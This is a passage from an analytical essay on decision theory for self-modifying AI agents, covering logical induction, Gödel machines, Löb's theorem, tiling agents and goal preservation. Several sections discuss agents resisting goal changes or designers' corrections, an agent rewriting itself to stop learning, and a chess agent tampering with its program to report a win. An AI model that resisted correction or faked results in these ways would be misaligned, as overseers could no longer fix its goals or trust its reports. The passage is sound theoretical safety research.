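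An agent could not wait that long anyway. Calude and Stay cite a Goldbach program of 3,484 bits, for which the threshold would be about 10<sup>2099</sup> steps. The 25-state Turing machine for the conjecture takes about 335 bits, which would still put the threshold at around 10<sup>200</sup> steps. They also point out that someone could design a computer on which the Goldbach program was a single symbol, making the threshold tiny without adding evidence about the conjecture.

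Proof works better than statistics for very short programs. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* describes how researchers ran every program of up to 84 bits on one simple model of a computer, for up to 100 instructions each. They proved that any program still running at that point would never stop.

Number theory gives a better reason to be 99 per cent sure about the Goldbach program, which is not a random program. A formula that Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed in the 1920s suggests that an even number just above the verified range can be split into two primes in more than 10<sup>15</sup> ways, and that larger numbers generally have even more. A counterexample would have none. The formula is unproved, but it fits the numbers that people have checked.

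### Goals that nobody can check

Some goals can be achieved without anyone ever being able to confirm it. Suppose an agent has to start one of two programs, and its utility is 1 if that program never stops and 0 if it does. One program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that it will run for ever. The other searches for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that there isn't one. The expected utilities are 0.99 and 0.95, so the agent starts the Goldbach program. It doesn't need to know whether the conjecture is true or watch the program afterwards.

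Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations for quantities like this, which have a definite value that the agent may be unable to work out. One of their examples is a quantity that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation with precision k is

E(X) = (1/k) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)].

If X is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then every term in the brackets equals the credence in success, and so does the average. The formula also handles partial success. A logical inductor's expectations converge, as its credences do.

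Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses a similar idea to challenge a common view of utility, which he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent has a utility function that calculates a score from a complete description of a possible world. Demski keeps expected utility but drops the requirement that the agent be able to calculate the score of a whole world. The agent only needs expectations for the events it can think about.

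A simple example of his case is an agent that wants someone to press a button as late as possible, but not never. Suppose a press on day n has utility 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup> and no press at all has utility 0. After a million days without a press, the final utility could still be either almost 1 or 0, so a program that reads a world's history day by day could never calculate its utility if nobody ever presses the button. But if the agent believes that someone tosses a coin each day and presses the button the first time it lands heads, the expected utility is the sum of 2<sup>−n</sup>(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>) over all n, which is 2/3.

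It is less clear how often agents will be this lucky. If a program presses the button when it halts, the expectation depends on whether the program ever halts. The agent then has to assign a probability to halting, and it may only be able to improve that estimate gradually, but it can still use the estimate to choose an action. A goal can therefore stay fixed and guide an agent's actions even if the agent can never find out whether it has achieved the goal.

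### Credences for real agents

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". To set each day's prices, it searches by brute force through every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences being traded. With 300 sentences, there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways. The algorithm also doesn't decide what is worth thinking about, which an agent with limited time would need to do.

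Even with unlimited speed, the guarantees only apply in the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and restored the normal prices the next day, the agent would still count as a logical inductor. Mercier and colleagues consider credences that a program can only approach in the limit to be as useless in practice as those that arithmetic cannot define at all, because the agent never knows how close it has got. That seems too harsh for logical inductors, which learn many patterns well before the proofs arrive, though nobody can say in advance how long the learning will take.

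*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats limited computation less generally. It concerns an AI that estimates probabilities it lacks the computing power to work out exactly, and it assumes a limit on how far each estimate is likely to be from the exact figure. If an agent estimates a 15 per cent chance of a findable proof and its error is probably below 2 percentage points, it can be fairly confident that the exact figure is above the 10 per cent threshold for continuing. The paper applies the limit only to a chosen family of questions and allows a small chance that the error exceeds it. Some restriction like this is unavoidable, because a program that could guarantee any desired accuracy for every statement of arithmetic would be computing the credences that Mercier and colleagues proved uncomputable.

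The proof-seeking agent could also use its track record. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) treats mathematical reasoning as a search with a budget and a probability of success, and notes that researchers already score theorem-proving programs by the share of test problems they solve within a fixed number of attempts. An agent that had proved half of a set of similar conjectures within its usual budget could start by giving itself a 50 per cent chance of proving a new one. That estimate would probably be too high for a famous open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, because test problems usually have known proofs and many people have already failed to prove Goldbach's.

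The agent's first guess doesn't have to be very accurate, since stopping about a week early or late makes little difference. If it starts at 30 per cent instead of 50, it will stop after about 14 days, and if it starts at 70 per cent, after about 30.

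## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its goal

The proof-seeking agent that gave up on Goldbach's conjecture after 22 days followed a stopping rule that its designer had written. A self-modifying agent, which can rewrite its own program, could replace that rule or delete its goal. If it would choose to delete the goal, it would have the flexibility that Clark thought every mind needs. The usual argument is that it would choose to keep the goal.

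### Judging a rewrite by the present goal

Suppose the agent expects to gain 29 points by searching for a proof, and considers a rewrite that would make it value counting to ten instead. It judges the rewrite by its present utility function, which gives no points for counting. The rewrite scores 0 and the unchanged program scores 29, so the agent keeps its goal, even though its rewritten successor would count to ten and succeed completely by its own standard.

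The argument gives the agent a reason to keep its utility function, but not the rest of its program. A successor with a faster proof-checker would score higher than 29, so the agent would adopt it. If the designer had forgotten the stopping rule, the agent would have a reason to add one, because it loses a point for each day of a hopeless search. It could do this only if some part of it was free to consider the change during the search.

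The AI researcher Steve Omohundro is the best-known advocate of this argument. His example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that values only playing chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

Omohundro allows for exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a system losing a war might accept changes that save some of its goals if the alternative is destruction. A chess robot whose owners were about to scrap it would agree to spend half its time on checkers, since half as much chess is better than none. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it. All these agents use their old goals to decide whether to adopt new ones. The argument therefore shows only that an agent would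 need a reason that counts under its current goal before it changed that goal.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed an AI that would apply a similar test to the goals its programmers gave it. It would treat each line of their code as evidence of what they thought it should do. If they wrote in a craving for ice cream, the AI would keep it only if it considered their opinion a good enough reason to eat ice cream. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal system "needs to survive its own judgement", and accepted that this might be partly circular. The AI could correct a final goal that its programmers had got wrong, but only because they had designed it to treat their instructions as fallible.

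### Loosemore's prediction

Richard Loosemore expected this kind of correction even in an AI whose designers had not planned for it. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), the paper behind the LessWrong debate, describes an AI that reasons with explicit statements and maximises expected utility. The AI knows that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Yet when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan must be a mistake, it goes ahead as though its reasoning could not have failed. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argues that no coherent intelligence could accept it while knowing that it makes errors.

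He predicts that such an AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to use many constraints instead of a single top goal, an arrangement he prefers and calls swarm relaxation. He points out that about seven billion minds of roughly this kind already existed, but nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

The prediction is plausible for an agent that treats its conclusions as final, because it will make mistakes that lower its score under its own utility function. But an agent can doubt all its conclusions and still have a fixed ranking of outcomes. The nanny's ranking gives no weight to its programmers' wishes, so their protest doesn't lower the plan's score. The nanny can admit that it might be wrong about the drip, recheck its calculations, and find that the plan still scores highest, so it has no contradiction to repair.

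Loosemore knew of the related reply that critics like him assume an AI will share human values. He rejected it, saying he was asking only for logical consistency. But an agent can be consistent without caring about what its programmers intended.

The programmers could make their intentions part of the goal, for example by adding code that checks the AI's plans with them. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since an AI that is supposed to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right if the AI must follow the check before it does anything, but Yudkowsky's warning applies if the AI is told to maximise approval. In both cases the designers have to build in the concern for their intentions, so Loosemore gives no reason to expect an AI to develop it by itself.

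### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes the goal-preservation argument part of an agent's design. It starts with two programs that share the computer's time. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary problem solver. The other, the proof searcher, looks for provable improvements to the whole machine, including itself. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, the environment, the rewards and costs of actions, and the utility function.

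A rewrite happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs a proof technique, which is a program that writes out a proof. It can add only axioms, statements that follow from earlier lines, and readings of the machine's own memory.
2. The technique also writes a candidate program to replace some or all of the present software.
3. If the proof ends by showing that switching to the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than not switching, the machine checks that there is still time to do it.
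4. At the stated time, the machine hands control to the candidate, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The proof has to establish that u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t), where u is the present utility function. The machine can prove this without calculating either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

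"Do not switch" includes continuing to search for a better rewrite. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 10 points but would do better to wait a day for one worth 15. Switching now is then the worse choice, so the machine cannot prove from true axioms that it is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher could produce later. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the first one makes possible.

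The machine can also change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is an improvement according to the current function. Someone asked Schmidhuber whether it might switch to a bogus function with huge rewards. He replied that it couldn't, because those rewards would not count in the proof.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Suppose a rewrite relies on Goldbach's conjecture to skip a slow check. It gains 5 points if the conjecture is true and loses 100 if it is false. An agent that was 99 per cent sure of the conjecture would expect to gain 3.95 points and would accept the rewrite. But the Gödel machine's axioms use ordinary probability theory, which does not allow a probability between 0 and 1 for a mathematical conjecture, even an unproved one. If the conjecture is true but unprovable from those axioms, the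 machine will never prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, so it will never make the change.

Schmidhuber accepts this limitation, saying that the machine ignores such improvements. It misses out on 5 points but doesn't wait for a proof, because the acting program keeps running in its own share of the time. The searcher doesn't get stuck on one proof either, because its version of Levin search works in phases. In phase i, a technique with initial probability P gets at most 2<sup>i</sup> × P steps, so one with probability 1/8 gets up to 128 steps in phase 10 and up to 256 in phase 11.

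This is a good answer to Clark for the searcher, but the acting program could still stall. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and gets a reward for staying alive. Suppose its initial acting program spends every step testing Goldbach's conjecture on even numbers. The searcher can save the robot by proving that driving to a petrol depot would give it a longer life, without settling the conjecture or even proving that the tests will never end. But the robot may run out of petrol before the searcher finds that proof.

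There are also environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful. It then keeps its initial software, so whether it stalls depends on how well the designer wrote the acting program. The searcher keeps using its share of the time forever, because the machine needs a proof even to change how the two programs divide the time, which is one of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber describes.

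### If the axioms are wrong

The optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they aren't, they prove every statement, including that the machine should replace itself with a program that does nothing. The searcher might never find that proof, but the theorem no longer rules out the replacement.

For the theorem to apply to the real world, the axioms must also be true of the robot and its surroundings, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Suppose one axiom states that the robot's tank holds 50 litres when it holds only 5. The axioms could still be consistent, and the robot could correctly derive from them that it should delete its refuelling program for the next 40 hours, but it would run out of petrol after 5 hours.

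Schmidhuber suggests using probabilities to deal with faulty hardware. If the axioms assign a probability of 0.999 to a memory chip working, a failure doesn't contradict them. This helps with faults the designer foresaw, but that probability could still be wrong. And if the designer makes a mistake in the axioms that define the utility function, the machine will preserve the mistaken goal just as it would have preserved the right one.

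If the candidate program includes a new proof searcher, the machine must also show that it can rely on proofs it has not yet examined, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far it can do so.

### Three ways to judge a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of the goal-preservation argument for agents that are perfectly rational. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives an observation after each one. Its policy is the rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. Each action has two parts. The first affects the world, and the second determines what the agent will be like at the next step:

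- In policy modification, the second part selects the policy that will choose the next action.
- In utility modification, it selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step, and the agent then follows a policy that is best for that function.

The utility function gives each step between 0 and 1 points and weights later steps less, by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the most an agent can get in total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points.

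In their example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects to average 0.5 points a step, or 5 in total, if it keeps pursuing its present goal. A successor that didn't care about winning might still average 0.1, or 1 in total. Whether the AI uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

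| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Present | The successor's | 5 | 1 |
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Any | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Its present one | 5 | 5 |

The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, and might then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent assumes it will carry on playing as before however it changes itself, so it has no preference about whether to do so and might damage itself by accident.

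Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. At each step, if a successor policy would do worse after some observation the agent might receive, choosing it has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

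The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might be programmed to act badly in situations that never arise. The theorem also doesn't prevent other kinds of cheating. The realistic chess player won't change its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

### Agents that break the conditions

The 2018 *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Lea and Hutter lists three conditions for an agent to preserve its goal and names common kinds of AI that can violate them. All its examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

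To keep its goal, the agent must evaluate possible futures with its current utility function. Model-free agents don't do this, because they learn which actions have led to high rewards without modelling why. If such an agent happened to find a way to make its reward signal always read 1, it would learn to do that again.

The agent must also foresee how a modification would change its future behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how good an action is by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. An agent that learned this way could overlook that an action would leave it with a worse policy.

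Finally, the utility function must not itself reward the change. A chess player that got a point each time it adopted a new goal would violate this condition. More plausibly, an agent that learns its goals from people may have a utility function that rewards changing those goals. But some designs for learning goals have the opposite problem. Everitt and colleagues note that if the utility function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges its future by the function it has now. For the same reason, it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal.

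An intelligent agent therefore keeps its goal only if it evaluates its own future in a particular way, and some widely used learning methods don't do this.

### Small mistakes that grow

A perfectly rational agent always knows which available action has the highest expected utility. For an agent that could rewrite itself using an unproved conjecture, this might mean knowing whether the conjecture is true. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the same model and asked what happens if the agent is slightly less than perfect. They compared four kinds of imperfection:

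- The agent doesn't always choose the best action.
- Its utility function differs slightly from the correct one.
- Its beliefs about the environment are slightly inaccurate.
- It discounts the future too heavily.

They found that only the first can make performance decay over time. Suppose the agent's choices lose it at most ε points of expected utility, as judged at the start. By step t, the value it is losing from that step onward can be as high as

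min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and the maximum of 10 from step 45 onward.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point each day by pressing a button, and it replaces itself with a successor that will stop pressing on day 45 and never start again. On day 1, all the points from day 45 onward are worth only about 0.097 points, so the replacement is within the permitted error of 0.1. From day 45, the successor earns none of the points the original agent wanted. The possible loss grows more slowly for a more patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 689 steps to reach its maximum.

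The other three imperfections do not build up like this. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 points, whether we measure from day 1 or day 45. If its beliefs are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65 points. These agents never choose a successor that looks worse to them, and their judgment of what is worse stays nearly right.

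These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that most imperfect agents would decay this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. By the agent's discounted standard it has lost very little, so the decay matters only to someone who cares about day 45 for its own sake.

The contrast between agents that can and cannot rewrite themselves also depends on how we limit their mistakes. A fixed program that stopped pressing the button on day 45 would do just as badly, and it would also be within 0.1 of the best on day 1. Tětek and colleagues' definition is meant to exclude such a program by applying the limit in every situation the agent could reach. For a self-modifying agent, their theorem applies the limit only at the start, because a different policy may be in use later.

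Still, an agent may want to keep its goal and fail. Even if it judges every rewrite by its original utility function, it may misjudge one and lose the goal. Real agents are likely to make such mistakes because they cannot work out all the consequences of a new program before running it.

### Tests in place of proofs

Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that are named after the Gödel machine but need no proofs. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It begins with one agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. New versions that can still edit code join the archive. After 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software problems had risen from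 20 to 50 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout.

In October 2025 a group that included Schmidhuber described the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agent to modify by how well each agent's descendants score. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, in which the value of a rewrite includes the value of the later rewrites it leads to.

Tests can detect improvements that no one can prove. A rewrite that relied on Goldbach's conjecture would pass if it worked on the test problems, and a time limit ensures that each test ends. But a good score can be due to luck. If two equally good agents each solve 45 per cent of tasks on average, the newer one will beat the older by at least 10 tasks on a set of 100 about 9 per cent of the time. Even a reliable score shows performance only on the kinds of task in the test.

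These systems also keep their goal for a different reason than the original Gödel machine does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code, but the researchers fix the scoring and how the system chooses agents from the archive. An agent that stopped trying to solve programming tasks would score badly and have few descendants, so selection tends to preserve the goal whether or not the agents would choose to keep it.

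## Whether an agent can trust its own rewritten version

An agent that wants a guarantee about everything a new program will do needs a proof that covers decisions the program has not made yet, rather than a test score. Here incompleteness does cause trouble for an agent with a fixed goal, through a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let A be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem states that S proves A whenever S proves "if S proves A, then A".

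Goldbach's conjecture shows how restrictive this is. Anyone who thinks Peano arithmetic is sound will agree that if it proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove this "if" statement only if it already proves the conjecture.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
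2. Add "A is false" to the axioms of S and call the larger system S\*. Then S\* proves that S does not prove A, since otherwise A would be true.
3. If S does not prove A, adding "A is false" to S cannot produce a contradiction. S\* can carry out this argument too, so S\* proves that S\* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S\* is therefore inconsistent. Since S and "A is false" together lead to a contradiction, S proves A.

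### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a cautious agent with a fallback policy, which supplies a default action such as doing nothing. The agent also has a suggester, a clever program that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester can propose a different action, but only with a proof, in some system T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if not.

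Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Now suppose it controls the robot that needs petrol, and its fallback is to stay parked at a depot. It considers replacing its suggester with one that finds proofs ten times faster, while keeping T and its utility function. This looks obviously safe, but to approve the change the agent has to prove in T that the new version will do at least as well as staying parked. It could try the following argument:

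1. The new version's code shows that it will either stay parked or make a trip that comes with a valid proof in T.
2. If it stays parked, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If it makes a trip, T proves that the trip is at least as good as staying parked.
4. Therefore the trip is at least as good as staying parked.

The agent cannot get from the third step to the fourth, because it would need to prove, for every trip the new version might make, that if T proves the trip is at least as good as staying parked, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for trips that it already proves to be at least as good as staying parked. To cover every trip, T would have to prove that staying parked is the worst thing the robot could do.

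Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves successors very like itself, which approve similar successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out every trip in advance and checking the proofs itself, but it would then have to do all the new suggester's work first. A faster successor is meant to find things its maker has not found. MIRI calls reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot predict what a mind smarter than their own will do.

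An agent does not fully solve its problem by leaving its code unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat this choice as one more choice of successor, because tomorrow's agent will also act on proofs that today's agent has not seen. Any plan that relies on those proofs needs the same missing step.

The obstacle limits what the agent can justify, but it does not show that the agent's goal will drift. The faster version has the same utility function, and if T is sound, it will do at least as well as the agent would by staying parked, whether or not the agent can prove this. If the agent insists on a proof, it will turn down the upgrade and keep both its program and its goal. The flexible goals that Clark recommended would not help, because an agent that wanted proof that its successor would drop goals at the right moments would face the same obstacle.

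### Counting down from level 5

One way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker system than its maker. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ZFC. T<sub>1</sub> is T<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves about whole numbers is true. T<sub>2</sub> adds the same axioms about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>4</sub>, because the missing step is one of T<sub>5</sub>'s axioms.

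That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>3</sub>, but after five rewrites the agent is at T<sub>0</sub> and can no longer use the argument. Starting at a higher level only delays this. Even an agent that used all the levels combined would have to choose a specific level for its successor, such as a million, and the countdown would begin there.

Each rewrite also makes the agent a weaker mathematician. For example, T<sub>5</sub> proves that T<sub>4</sub> is consistent, but T<sub>4</sub> does not prove its own consistency. The agent would lose a level with each rewrite, even one that only made its suggester slightly faster.

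### The button that nobody presses

Logicians can use Gödel's methods of self-reference to give the agent an axiom stating that whatever its own system proves is true, but the system would then prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show how this kind of trust can go wrong even without formal logic.

Suppose an agent's goal is to press a certain button at some point, and it doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, the same program faces the same choice the next day. The agent reasons as follows:

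- Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
- If it presses the button, it achieves the goal.
- If it waits, it will first have proved that a later agent will press the button, and whatever it proves is true.
- Either way, some agent will press the button after today, so waiting does no harm.

The agent therefore waits. The next day it has the same program and the same reasons, so it waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. This failure is stranger than the endless Goldbach search, because the agent could finish its task in one step and is certain every day that the task will get done.

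The mistake is to assume that whatever a successor proves is true, even when its proof depends on the same assumption about the next successor. No agent has a reason of its own to believe that anyone will press the button. If the agents knew that the button would stop working after day 1,000, the agent on that day would have to press it, and the earlier agents could safely rely on that. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the paradox as a problem with "infinite buck-passing".

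An agent that uses ZFC doesn't make this mistake. It can't prove that its successor will get the button pressed, so it falls back on pressing the button today. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

Giving each successor its own system does not necessarily help. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic. If each system proves that the next is sound, the theorem implies that none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. The button example suggests why. If each agent in a chain used the next system in the series, every agent could prove that a later one would press the button. They would all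 wait, so each would have proved something false.

### Trusting a successor about some things

An agent can trust its successors for ever if it trusts them only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite series of sound systems, each of which proves that the next one's Goldbach-type theorems are true. Each successor uses the next system in the series.

In a world that a program could simulate, "the AI never destroys the world" is a Goldbach-type statement, because a single violation would refute it. "The AI eventually presses the button" isn't of this type, since no number of days without a press would refute it. The agent can therefore trust its successors' proofs that they will never do something forbidden, but not their proofs that they will do something at an unspecified time. If the AI had to press the button by day 30, this problem would disappear,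 because a program could check the claim by then.

Discounting later rewards has a similar effect. If the agent can earn up to 1 point a day and its discount factor is 0.9, all the rewards after day 100 are worth less than 0.0003 points. The claim that one plan is at least as good as another then becomes a claim about every finite stretch of days, with an allowance for the rewards that come later. This is a Goldbach-type statement, so an agent can trust its successors' proofs of it.

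But a discount does not suit every goal. The contributor who described the buck-passing asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who thinks no finite length of time would be enough cannot express that view with a discount of this kind.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically remove the procrastination paradox either. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues described a system that can estimate its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox affects this system in almost the same form.

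A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed a less demanding rule. The agent only has to prove that its successor will act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and will build only agents with the same restrictions. It can prove this by reading the successor's code. The agent still cannot prove that the successor's actions will be safe, but its designers may be satisfied if they trust T. The rule also prevents every later agent from adopting a better system than T, and the commenter asked whether that drawback was too severe.

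Löb's theorem can sometimes help an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a chain of agents that all use Peano arithmetic and can continue, quit or explode. Ideally, every agent continues. Each agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic proves will yield at least the payoff being considered.

Suppose an agent's successor considers exploding before it considers any other action. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, the successor could use it to prove that exploding pays well. The agent can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can't rule out that its successor will explode.

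Now suppose every agent considers continuing first. Let C be the statement "every agent continues", and suppose that C implies that continuing is good enough. If Peano arithmetic proves C, every agent will find a proof that continuing is good enough and will continue, which makes C true. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C. These agents can trust one another, but only because a proof of C would cause them to continue.

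The 2013 draft left two larger problems open. First, new evidence can lower a probability, though it cannot invalidate a proof, so a successor with more evidence may rightly reverse its maker's conclusion. Second, an agent with limited computation cannot find the best possible successor, and if it accepts any that is good enough, it may accept one far worse than it could have built. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on a later MIRI workshop, says the existing methods deal with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". It adds that their success on these two examples makes their flaws harder to see.

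### Whether an agent needs proof at all

An agent that acts in the world can never be certain of achieving its goal. The robot cannot prove that the next depot will have petrol, and if it waited for such a proof it would never leave. An agent could instead take whatever action has the highest expected utility. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for agents that maximise utility. Because proving that an AI will behave ethically is so difficult, he proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

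The Löbian obstacle remains even when the agent is uncertain about petrol, because the cautious agent already allows for that uncertainty. It has to prove only that a trip has at least as much *expected* utility as staying parked, and the calculation can include a 10 per cent chance that the depot is empty. The difficult part is proving what the successor's program will do, and the agent can read that program exactly. Under Hibbard's proposal, though, an agent could still avoid the obstacle by accepting its successor if it estimated a 99.9 per cent chance that the change was an improvement.

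Yudkowsky wants something like proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure, a million rewrites have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. An agent could instead halve the permitted risk at every rewrite, starting at one in a million, which would keep the total below two in a million for ever, but it would soon have trouble checking that it had met the limit. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

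Hibbard also argues that AI designs should use only finite sets, because our universe is finite. In a finite world with a known last day, the procrastination paradox disappears, just as it does if the button stops working after day 1,000. The agent could also avoid the Löbian obstacle in principle, by checking everything its successor might do in every possible state. But this would take far too long even for a tiny memory, as would Powell's method for predicting whether a machine will halt.

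Yudkowsky replied in advance to the objection that real agents always have limited resources. He agreed that describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he thought that anyone who couldn't describe even the unlimited player must be confused about chess or about how a computer could play it, and would have no hope of designing a limited one. He argued that someone who cannot solve the simple problems in the draft must likewise be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI, though he admitted that the comparison might not hold.

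A critic in the discussion doubted that work on this model would be relevant to real AI. He suggested the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions as other models of a self-improving AI, and thought there might be billions more. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise list of what the model could not do would already be progress.

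Yudkowsky seems right that the unsolved case reveals a gap in understanding, since more computing power would not solve it. His argument gives much less reason to expect a particular AI to fail. People rely on their own later judgement every day without a theory that justifies it, although they can't rewrite their brains a million times.

### Trust in later beliefs

An agent that maximises expected utility must still judge how far to trust its successor. Demski and his co-authors, in the 2025 paper discussed below, credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Logical inductors show how much such agents can trust themselves. Their credences behave like market prices that no efficient trader can exploit for ever.

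Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a logical inductor does not expect its credences to move in a particular direction. If its credence in Goldbach's conjecture is 98 per cent today, it expects its credence at a chosen later date to be about 98 per cent too. Its credences act as share prices, so if it reliably expected a rise to 99 per cent, a trader could buy at 98 cents and make an average profit of 1 cent a share.

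"Logical Induction" also proves a stronger kind of self-trust. If the inductor supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above 99 per cent, its present credence in the claim, under that supposition, is at least about 99 per cent. It doesn't need to know what calculations would produce the later credence.

The threshold has to be slightly blurred because of sentences such as "tomorrow my credence in this sentence will be below 50 per cent". If tomorrow's credence is above 50 per cent, the sentence is false, so an agent that knew this exactly would have no reason to trust tomorrow's credence. With a blurred threshold, the agent can trust its later credence without having to determine whether that credence is above or below 50 per cent.

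A logical inductor built on Peano arithmetic always remains somewhat uncertain whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, as it does about other true statements it cannot prove. But it becomes almost certain that no proof of a realistic length leads to a contradiction. If a successor will only ever find proofs that short, this may be all the assurance its maker needs.

These guarantees concern beliefs rather than decisions, and an agent that agrees with its later beliefs can still procrastinate. It could be certain every day that it will press the button later, and so agree perfectly with its later self, but never press the button.

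### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not interfere with its own later choices. It uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under this theory, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

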